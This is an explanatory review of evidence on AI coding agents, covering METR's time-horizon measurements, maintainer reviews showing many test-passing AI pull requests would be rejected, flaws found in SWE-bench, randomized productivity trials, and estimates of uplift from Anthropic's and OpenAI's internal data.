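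Six jobs and models from 2024 cannot show how well agents handle unfamiliar code today. A newer test, Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), uses private code licensed from companies, and agents have to work out each company's own rules, such as those for billing and tax. In September the best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 running in the company's Claude Code software, solved 38.8%. This low score suggests that context is still a problem, but the test has only ten tasks, and they may also be hard for other reasons.

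### Does the slope matter more than the level?

No model that METR had tested had a success rate above 30% on the messier half of METR's tasks. Witkin argues that METR should have made this its headline result because those tasks are more realistic, and that the work would then have had far less impact.

Witkin has a point about emphasis, because most people who saw the famous graph never learned how much worse agents did on messier tasks. But the 30% is a poor measure of performance on real work. Messier tasks also tend to be longer, so agents would do worse on them even if messiness made no difference. On the other hand, even tasks in the messier half can be much tidier than most professional work, which suggests 30% is too high. The figure is also old, from a paper whose best model, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of under two hours.

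METR responds as it does to critics of its human times, arguing that how fast the time horizon grows matters more than its current length. In Kwa and colleagues' example, halving o1's horizon would delay agents with a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, while making the horizon take twice as long to double would delay them by 4.8 years.

If horizons on messy and tidy work did grow at the same rate, messiness would delay agents' progress without stopping it. For example, if horizons were 30 times shorter on messy work, the delay would be about a year and a half at the current pace. The gap at any one moment could still be large, since an agent with a 30-hour horizon on tidy tasks would have a one-hour horizon on messy ones. An employer deciding what to delegate today therefore needs to know the current horizon on messy work as well as the growth rate.

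METR's data do not establish that the growth rates are equal. Both halves gained 40 percentage points, but equal gains in success rates can correspond to different growth in horizons. For example, if success rose from 10% to 50% on the messier tasks and from 40% to 80% on the others, the odds of success would be multiplied by nine on the messier tasks and by six on the others, so the messier tasks would be catching up. The comparison also covers only tasks that score 8 or less, so it cannot show what happens on work that scores 12.

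Agents could improve faster on tidy work than on messy work. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from training on tasks that code can grade, and the messiness comparison ended in May 2025, so it would miss any change since then. METR adds in its January note that it mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within a year or two, which could favour work where progress is fastest. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is already growing, based on OpenAI's and Google's data about their internal work.

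### Horizons in other fields

A similar trend appears on tests other than METR's own. In July 2025, METR estimated horizons from published scores on nine existing benchmarks. On science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming, models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and those horizons were doubling every two to six months. METR's software tasks fell in the middle of this group.

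On tests of operating a computer through its screen or web pages, horizons were far shorter but growing about as fast, roughly two years behind. Inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures on one of these tests, so a single weak skill can keep horizons short across a whole field. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of only about two minutes on the physical task of making coffee in the real world, according to METR's January note.

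No field showed growth clearly slower than exponential. But many of the estimates are rough. For several benchmarks METR had only an overall score, so it had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. All the data except Tesla's come from benchmarks, which METR expects to be easier than real work in the same field. The study makes it unlikely that the trend is specific to METR's tasks, but it cannot show whether messy work follows it.

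One result from software itself doesn't fit the pattern. SWE-Lancer is a collection of freelance programming jobs with the prices clients paid. Expensive jobs should generally take longer, so agents should fail at them more often, but o1's success rate had no significant relationship to price. According to METR's January note, the reason is still unclear. Price may be a poor guide to working time, or the time a human needs may predict an agent's success less well on real jobs than on METR's tasks.

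### Weeks of work with an exact specification

Agents can already finish some projects far longer than their measured horizons. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) introduced a benchmark of such projects in April as evidence that AI can do some coding tasks that would take a person weeks. METR funded the benchmark and developed it with the research group Epoch AI. In each task, an agent must rebuild an entire existing program without seeing its code or using the internet. The 25 programs include data tools, interpreters for programming languages, and cryptography and compression software.

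The agent gets the program's documentation and some example tests. It can also run the original program on any input and see the output. Its own version must produce exactly the same output on hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests because an agent could otherwise store the expected answers in a table instead of writing a working program. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the new program passes every test.

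One of the programs, gotree, is a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. The result passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so it strictly counts as a failure, but the one fault was in a rare use of a minor command. Epoch AI believes the same job would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks, or about 80 to 680 working hours. METR had put the horizon of the previous model, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours.

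These human times are estimates, and nobody has checked them by having an engineer rebuild gotree. The original programs are also public, so models may have seen their code during training. Epoch AI screened for memorised code and found that agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on some that did. Memorisation therefore probably does not explain most of the results, though it may have helped. Opus 4.7 had the highest benchmark score, 56%, according to The Decoder, and every model failed on the most complex programs. One attempt at a large program ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

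MirrorCode's tasks are very long but have almost none of the messiness of ordinary projects. The agent can settle any question about what the new program should do by checking the original. It can run the visible tests whenever it likes, nothing changes while it works, and a mistake wastes only time and money. It doesn't need to know about a company's customers or priorities, because its only job is to match the original. Length alone is therefore a smaller obstacle than METR's time horizons suggest, at least when an agent can keep checking its work against an exact standard.

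Some real software work is like this. A team that moves an old program into a newer language can compare the two versions' output at every step. A compiler, Cotra's example of a precisely specified project, has a language definition to follow and can have thousands of test programs. On most projects, however, deciding exactly what the software should do is a large part of the work, and in MirrorCode someone has already done it. An agent's success at a month-long project may depend less on the project's length than on whether anyone can write a precise test of the result. The same may be true of harmful projects, some of which have a clear test of success, such as whether a break-in worked.

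## Does code that passes the tests survive human review?

A test suite is a set of small programs that run a piece of software and check that it does what it should. For example, one task on stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library, was to write a function that extracts part of a text without splitting an emoji, which a computer may store as several characters. The task has 26 tests. One checks that the function returns "hel" when given "hello" and told to extract the first three letters, and others use emoji, Hindi and Chinese. A function that passes all 26 probably works, but the tests can't show whether it has documentation or whether the library already had a tool for part of the job.

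Maintainers review a change before they merge it (add it to the project's official code), because they may have to look after it for years. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists six requirements. A change has to solve the problem, break nothing else, meet the project's build and style checks, include tests that would catch the original fault, touch only what it needs to, and be readable and consistent with the rest of the code. Ordinary test suites cover the first two, and only for situations that somebody thought to test.

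One task was to create a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning that a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the other lines straight to the screen's error output. Users see the same text either way. But if somebody later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each long warning would go to the file, and the rest would still appear on the screen. Under the project's criteria, this flaw is enough to reject the model's code.

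### Fifteen changes from early 2025

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared test results with human judgement on 18 real tasks, 15 from stdlib-js and three from Hypothesis, a tool for testing Python programs. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the tests, and passed all of a task's tests in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points).

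METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's changes, one per task, and looked for five kinds of failure. They excluded runs where the agent had found the original human solution online.

| Problem | Share of the 11 changes that failed the tests | Share of the 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
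| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code, such as code that is hard to read | 64% | 50% |

None of the 15 changes was ready to merge, and each had at least three of the five problems. Apart from faults in core functionality, the problems were about as common in changes that passed the tests as in those that failed. The researchers guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a change that had passed, about a third of the time a maintainer had taken to do the whole task. They thought this might help explain why experienced programmers had worked more slowly with AI in another METR study.

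Four passing changes are very few. If maintainers accepted half of all such changes, four rejections in a row would still happen one time in 16. The two projects also have unusually strict standards, the agent was simple, and METR's staff, not the maintainers, judged the changes.

### Maintainers review 296 AI changes

METR fixed several of these weaknesses in a larger study in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and one each from Sphinx (which builds documentation) and pytest (which runs tests). They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The pull requests came from GPT-5 and four Anthropic models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. Most of the tasks are small repairs. The original human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, compared with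 over 500 in the August study.

METR mixed the AI changes with 47 human-written ones that the projects had previously merged, and did not tell the maintainers which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. Reviewing is partly a matter of taste, and the refused changes were often nearly good enough, since the maintainers rated the human changes, on average, as 90% of the way to being mergeable.

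If reviewers refuse a third of the code that their own projects once accepted, a refusal of an AI's change is weaker evidence against it. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

adjusted rate = raw rate / 0.68

A model whose changes are good enough to merge on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted rate of 50%, because 34% is half the rate for the human code. The human changes all pass the tests, so the models' test scores need no adjustment.

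On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7), and the unadjusted rate was 34.9 points below. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and produced a mergeable change on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers would therefore merge about 40% of the changes that pass the tests, or just under 60% after the adjustment. METR's summary is that maintainers would reject roughly half of them.

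METR calculated its margins of error as if the 68% were exact, although it comes from only 47 reviews. With a sample that small, the true rate could be between about 55% and 81%. The average gap would then be between roughly 16 and 30 points, so it remains even at the low end. Changes that were nearly ready to merge don't account for all of it either. When METR counted as a pass every change that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to mergeable, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

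The gap was 18 points on scikit-learn, 23 on Sphinx and 43 on pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest changes, so that gap may partly reflect a strict reviewer. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon drops from about 50 minutes when judged by the tests to about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions, though METR warns that these estimates are unstable.

### Why the maintainers refused them

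The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal. The mildest was poor code quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions. A more serious reason was that the change broke something elsewhere in the project. The most serious was that the change didn't properly fix the problem, although it had passed the tests.

Maintainers rejected changes for different reasons depending on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its change had not solved the problem. They found hardly more acceptable changes from Claude Opus 4 than from 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's failures were changes that worked and were only badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

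This scale runs from badly written code, which slows later work, to repairs that pass the tests but don't work, which can reach users if nobody reads them. A company that relies on the tests alone can't tell the two apart.

### Is the gap growing?

The models' test scores rose faster than their acceptance rates, by 9.6 percentage points a year. If that continued, benchmarks would become steadily more misleading. But the standard error is 5.5 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from zero to 20 points. When METR counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. On scikit-learn, the gap appeared to shrink.

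The blog Entropic Thoughts drew a much stronger conclusion from METR's figures, that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. Its author found that a flat line predicted the later acceptance rates better than a rising one. Five models are too few to establish this. A commenter on *Are LLMs not getting better?* (2026), a forum copy of the post, points out that the flat line may partly come from the choice of models, since three of the five are Anthropic's Sonnet models, which were not the company's largest.

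Joel Becker, one of the researchers on the METR study, was far more optimistic about progress. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Becker argued that even a tenfold gap closes quickly when capabilities double every three to six months. At that pace, it would close in 10 to 20 months. This assumes that agents get better at writing acceptable code as fast as they get better at passing tests, and METR's data are too noisy to show whether they do.

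### One attempt and no feedback

The agents had only one attempt at each task, whereas the human contributors had already revised their 47 changes in response to maintainers' comments. METR therefore does not conclude that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions would probably solve many of the quality problems. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) supports this view, finding that real projects accepted agents' changes when the agents acted on reviewers' comments and moved towards what the reviewers wanted.

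The reviews were also slightly artificial. Projects normally run automatic checks on every proposed change, but METR could not provide these because it was using old versions of the code. Instead, it told the maintainers that the changes had passed a set of tests. It also favored the agents by removing debugging files they had left behind and asking the maintainers not to object to missing tests. In the August study, missing tests were a problem in all four of the changes that worked well enough to pass.

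### When good code fails the tests

METR assumed that maintainers would refuse every change that failed the tests. It checked this on 31 failing changes for 27 tasks and found a valid change for only one task. This supports the assumption, but the sample was small and not random. The true share of such tasks could be as high as 19%, which would remove about half of the 24-point gap.

There is good reason to doubt that benchmark tests reliably judge code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82.

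The most common fault was a test that accepts only one particular solution. One task requires a drawing tool to show the data types written in a program, but its tests check for a function named get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. Another task comes from a human change that fixed three separate problems. Its description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

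The 59.4% applies only to the hard tasks that OpenAI audited. Those 82 tasks are about 16% of all 500. If they are impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

Some models had memorised information about the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the task description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the software's published release notes. With some prompting, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of certain tasks. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the gap METR found, though, because maintainers should also accept a copy of a fix their project once merged fairly often.

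OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. If 30% are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests are too strict, but others are too lenient. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of tasks was that the tests check too little of what the task asks for, so an incomplete solution can pass.

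### Newer models against maintainers' standards

Nobody has repeated METR's blinded review with the models of late 2026. The closest substitutes are benchmarks whose criteria come from experienced programmers. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some of the criteria cover requirements that the instructions don't state. For example, if the instructions describe a bug in one place and the same bug exists in similar code nearby, the agent should fix both.

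Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. A change gets zero if it breaks any rule a maintainer would insist on, and loses some points for lesser faults. Software and a language model apply these criteria, so no maintainer reads the result. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, reports the share of passing changes separately, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which describes the previous version of the benchmark. That share must be at least as high as the score, because a passing change can earn less than full marks.

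*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven models on 100 tasks from 87 open-source projects. The typical request was 148 words long, and the typical solution changed 471 lines. With partial credit for incomplete work, Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full marks in all five attempts. Pigott chose tasks that were hard for current models, so the scores probably understate how well agents do on everyday changes. But they show that the best agents still can't be relied on to produce a complete solution to a difficult request.

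### What happens on real projects

Projects on GitHub now receive many pull requests from agents. They accept these less often than human ones, according to research summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). This was true even when the comparison was between pull requests that developers made with Claude Code and ones the same developers wrote themselves for the same projects, so users' inexperience is less likely to explain the difference.

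Acceptance rates are still a poor measure of quality. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) found that whether a project merges a change depends mostly on who submits it, for people and agents alike. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites one study in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of a human review, and another in which only 35.7% of the rejected ones were clear failures by the agent. Others were rejected for unrelated reasons, such as someone having already submitted the same fix or the reviewer losing interest. The acceptance rate on GitHub therefore likely overstates how often agents make mistakes, but some bad changes probably get through because many have no recorded review.

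Much of this research uses pull requests from 2025, but some newer evidence comes from June 2026, when a US export-control order made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for about two and a half weeks and most of its users in Claude Code went back to Opus 4.8. Their merge rates barely changed, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-written summary of a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard. The models may still differ in code quality, because programmers choose which changes to submit and can correct them first. With a weaker model, they might need more effort to get the same share of changes accepted.

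Agents' code seems to hold up about as well as human code once a project has merged it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Projects undid changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human changes, and changes by Cognition's Devin about 1.3 times as often. The other three agents showed no clear difference from people. Because the study covers only merged changes, it cannot show how good an agent's work is before anyone has selected or corrected it.

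## Do programmers get more done with AI?

An agent can write code good enough to merge and still take up more of a programmer's time than it saves, because somebody has to explain the job, wait for the result, check it, and repair it or throw it away. Time horizons don't include this work because they measure what an agent can do alone. It does affect uplift, which is how much better or faster people do something with AI than without it.

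Suppose a bug takes a programmer an hour to fix by hand. Instructing an agent, waiting for it and checking its fix take 25 minutes in all, and if the fix fails, the programmer still has to spend an hour fixing the bug by hand. With an agent that succeeds half the time, the job takes 55 minutes on average (25 plus half of 60), which saves five minutes. If the agent succeeds less than about 42% of the time, using it takes longer on average than fixing the bug by hand. A maintainer who could fix the same bug in 20 minutes would lose time by using the agent, even if it always succeeded.

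Becker (2025), in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, suggests that code may have to be right 95 to 99% of the time before programmers can accept it quickly without much checking. Splitting a job with an agent can also take longer than doing it all by hand. If the agent does the first half and the programmer has to do the second, the programmer may need to work out what the agent did before continuing.

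### Slower with AI in early 2025

METR measured the whole process in a randomized trial from February to June 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

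Each developer listed real tasks their project needed and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they could not make AI look more productive by splitting the same work into more tasks.

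The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%.

The margin of error runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the true slowdown could have been very small. The evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect is stronger, because even the low end of that range is 22 percentage points from their estimate.

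Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it. They also spent more time writing instructions and being idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

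- The developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it when it didn't help.
- They knew their projects so well that there was little for AI to add, and the slowdown was larger on tasks they knew better.
- The projects were large and complicated.
- The AI's code was unreliable, and most developers reported making major changes to it.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects.

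They found evidence against six other explanations, including cheating, an unfamiliar editor and the use of outdated models. The evidence on the remaining ten was unclear. One of these was a lack of skill with AI tools, a popular explanation at the time. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the rest, and nobody clearly improved over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. With only 16 developers, the trial could not reliably separate the explanations.

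Even in 2025, this result was not evidence that AI slowed down programmers in general. Becker and colleagues pointed out that AI might save a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The models in the study are also long out of date, as time horizons have grown more than tenfold since.

### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR (2026) published the results in February and gave reasons not to rely on them.

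| Developers | Trial | Change in time when AI was allowed | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February–June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the original 16 | From August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the later results rules out zero effect. They probably understate the benefit, though, because the developers who expected the most from AI avoided the experiment. More developers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. One compared working without it to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to take part.

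Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that took two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Leaving out a few such tasks can hide much of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI but 20 without it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, but if the developer holds back the tenth task, the trial will show no effect.

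Some developers also failed to finish tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others used several agents at once or did other work while an agent ran, so they could not easily tell how long each task took.

METR considers the data only "very weak evidence" for the size of the speedup, but thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states more confidently that the data suggest newer models "cause material acceleration". That conclusion rests partly on what developers told METR, and in the first trial developers were wrong about whether AI saved them any time. Turning down paid work to avoid coding by hand is better evidence than an opinion, but it doesn't prove that AI is faster, since some developers in the first trial used AI because it took less effort.

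### Other ways to measure uplift

Since fewer developers are willing to work without AI, METR has tried to estimate how long work done with AI would have taken without it. METR (2026) collected 5,305 sessions that seven of its technical staff had with Anthropic's Claude Code in January 2026. A language model read a shortened record of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, for the parts that succeeded. Depending on the person, the estimated time was 1.5 to 13 times the time actually spent.

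METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on uplift. When METR checked the language model against 34 human estimates, the model usually estimated longer times than people did. The method also counts work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand, which made up about 47% of the estimated time in a sample of eight pull requests from one staff member. And it covers only the jobs that people chose to give to Claude Code, not the rest of their work. Somebody who works four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings gets two and a half times as much done overall.

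The way the study counted human time may also have exaggerated the result. The study added up the ten-minute periods in which a person typed at least one message, so half an hour spent reading an agent's code without typing could be left out.

The person with the largest time savings ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one at a time. Running several agents at once may be a real advantage that METR's trials missed because they timed one task at a time. Or the extra agents may have been doing less important work.

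People's own estimates are lower than the top of that range. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of value were lower, with AI making their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Value rises less than speed when people use AI for less important tasks. Respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with it. The two groups were mostly different people doing different work, but the contrast is a reason to be cautious about the survey estimates. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about that trial.

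A newer experiment compares two AI models, so nobody has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (giving an existing AI model further training). People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the results that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

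Because the task was fixed, participants could not hold back the jobs that suit AI best. But the pilot covered only one task, with an exact measure of success (the script's running time), and nobody had to maintain the result for years. The participants also lacked the deep project knowledge that made the 2025 developers so hard to help. The pilot is good evidence that a better model can speed up this kind of work, but it cannot show how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

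### Anthropic's 45-fold increase in code

The effect appears much larger in Anthropic's own figures. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Both figures come from an October securities filing, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

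The 90% measures Claude's share of the code, not programmers' speed. A programmer could have an agent write every line and still spend as long on instructions and corrections as it would have taken to write the code by hand. The two figures are also hard to reconcile. If engineers produce 45 times as much code as in 2024 and still write 10% of it themselves, each writes 4.5 times as much by hand as an engineer's entire output in 2024. Claude's share would have to be about 98% for engineers to write no more by hand than they did then. Either the share is far above 90%, or the two figures count different things, such as contributions in one case and lines in the other.

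Writing more code also doesn't mean getting equally more done. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour a task was forecast to take, but they took longer to finish. Anthropic itself has warned against simply counting contributions, giving the example of a developer whose ten pull requests in a day include nine minor documentation updates and one critical change.

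Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in October 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even when AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. A reader objected that this would require the quality of Anthropic's code to have collapsed, when developers are still responsible for what they submit. But well-written code can still have little value. For example, a polished web page for following an experiment might pass review, though nobody would have spent two days building it by hand.

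Epoch AI raises the same problem with its own estimates for the engineers who build Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Without AI, those engineers would have built less or something else, so reproducing all their code by hand would take more time than AI saved them.

### Kwa's estimate of uplift from code volume

The volume of code may still be useful evidence. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, Kwa (2026), the first author of METR's original time-horizon paper, argued that this figure implies an uplift of more than two for Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree.

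Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so Kwa starts with a standard economic formula for combining two kinds of work, known as Cobb-Douglas:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If AI helps only with code, the amount of other work stays the same. Dividing research output with AI by research output without it then leaves

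U = M^β

where U is the uplift and M is how many times more code researchers produce. Kwa assumes that coding took half their time, so eight times as much code gives an uplift of √8, or 2.83.

This formula assumes that code can replace other work to a particular degree. To test that assumption, Kwa used a more general formula with an adjustable number, σ. The higher σ is, the more easily one kind of work can replace the other. When σ is low, more of one is of little use without the other.

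The choice of σ barely matters when code has grown eightfold, because the uplift is close to 2.8 whether σ is 0.5 or 2. If σ is 0.5, extra code is worth little and researchers move their time to other work, so they would produce eight times as much code only if AI made them about 23 times as fast at coding. If σ is 2, extra code is worth more and researchers spend most of their time on it, so AI need only have made them 4.8 times as fast. The larger speedup when σ is 0.5 almost offsets the lower value of the extra code.

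This happens because 8 is close to e², or about 7.4, where small changes in σ have no effect. The same isn't true of Anthropic's newer figure. The last column below applies Kwa's formulas to a 45-fold increase.

| σ | Uplift if code grew 8-fold | Uplift if code grew 45-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.83 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 12 |

The lowest of the new estimates is hard to believe, because it would be right only if researchers coded about 550 times as fast and spent only 4% of their time coding. Even without that estimate, the range is too wide to be very useful. The larger figure for code therefore gives a less certain estimate of uplift.

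All of these estimates also assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI, but AI may use more lines to do the same thing. Using a very uncertain estimate from METR's 2025 trial, Kwa calculates that AI might make code 1.83 times as long, which would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. In a version of the model where AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the same adjustment lowers the uplift from 2.33–2.66 to 1.84–2.08.

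Longer code probably doesn't explain most of the increase, though, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Output then rose to 5.8 times the old level in early 2026 and later to 8 times. Researchers may also be writing a lot of code that is barely useful. The general formula already accounts for some of this, because extra code adds less and less value when σ is low, so Kwa would lower the estimate further only if there were another reason to expect such code. For example, researchers may not divide their time as sensibly as the model assumes, and some may be coding more because AI has made it fun.

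Kwa considers about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate for coding agents alone, and any help with other work would add to it. That seems plausible for mid-2026, but the estimate depends heavily on the value of the extra code, which outsiders can't check. It also applies to individual researchers, and Anthropic's research as a whole would speed up by less because it depends on computing power too.

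### More code, but little more finished work

Most companies have seen much smaller increases in code than Anthropic. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Harvard researchers Chen and Stratton (2026) studied records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The records came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the researchers could compare changes at firms that had adopted them with changes at firms that had not. The comparison is fair only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the tools.

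After firms adopted agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of tasks and larger projects the firms finished rose only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant. Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase of more than 12%. They also checked whether firms had taken on bigger tasks instead, and found no sign of it.

Much of the extra effort seems to have gone into code review. Reviews took longer and had more comments, and programmers had to revise a larger share of their changes. When a team's agents write code faster than its reviewers can read it, more code sits waiting for review.

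The effect could be larger for people who use agents heavily, because the study averages over everyone at a firm, including those who hardly use them. The data end in March 2026, before the release of the best current models. But the analytics company Faros AI found a similar pattern in slightly later data on 22,000 developers, according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026). By May, individual developers were still producing more, but review times, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than those gains. Faros AI tracked what happened as AI use spread, so its figures are weaker evidence that AI was the cause.

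The results from the 718 firms are also a rough test of Kwa's simplest formula. If programmers spend half their time coding, 30% more code should mean about 14% more finished work, which is slightly more than Chen and Stratton's data allow. Code saved in commits, the smaller steps in which programmers record their changes, rose by 20%, which would mean just under 10% more finished work. So the formula may be about right for ordinary firms, but it is more likely to overestimate uplift than underestimate it.

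## How do agents fare on real work inside companies?

Company-wide totals can't show which jobs agents finish alone and which ones somebody has to rescue. The best public evidence on that comes from AI companies' records of the work their own staff hand to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers how often agents completed tasks for the company's researchers without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures for the longer tasks:

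| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success doubled in one group and nearly tripled in the other. But even in October, agents failed or needed help on most of these tasks.

Agents' success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded alone on 79% of tasks that involved watching for problems in training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. They succeeded alone on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

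### How OpenAI estimated success and task length

METR's timed human attempts and automatic scoring are impractical for everyday work, which people usually do only once and which often has no test of success. An earlier OpenAI report from September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), describes another approach. An AI agent reviewed records of the researchers' sessions and classified whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken, excluding those with uncertain outcomes. It updated this method for the November figures, so the two reports' numbers are not directly comparable.

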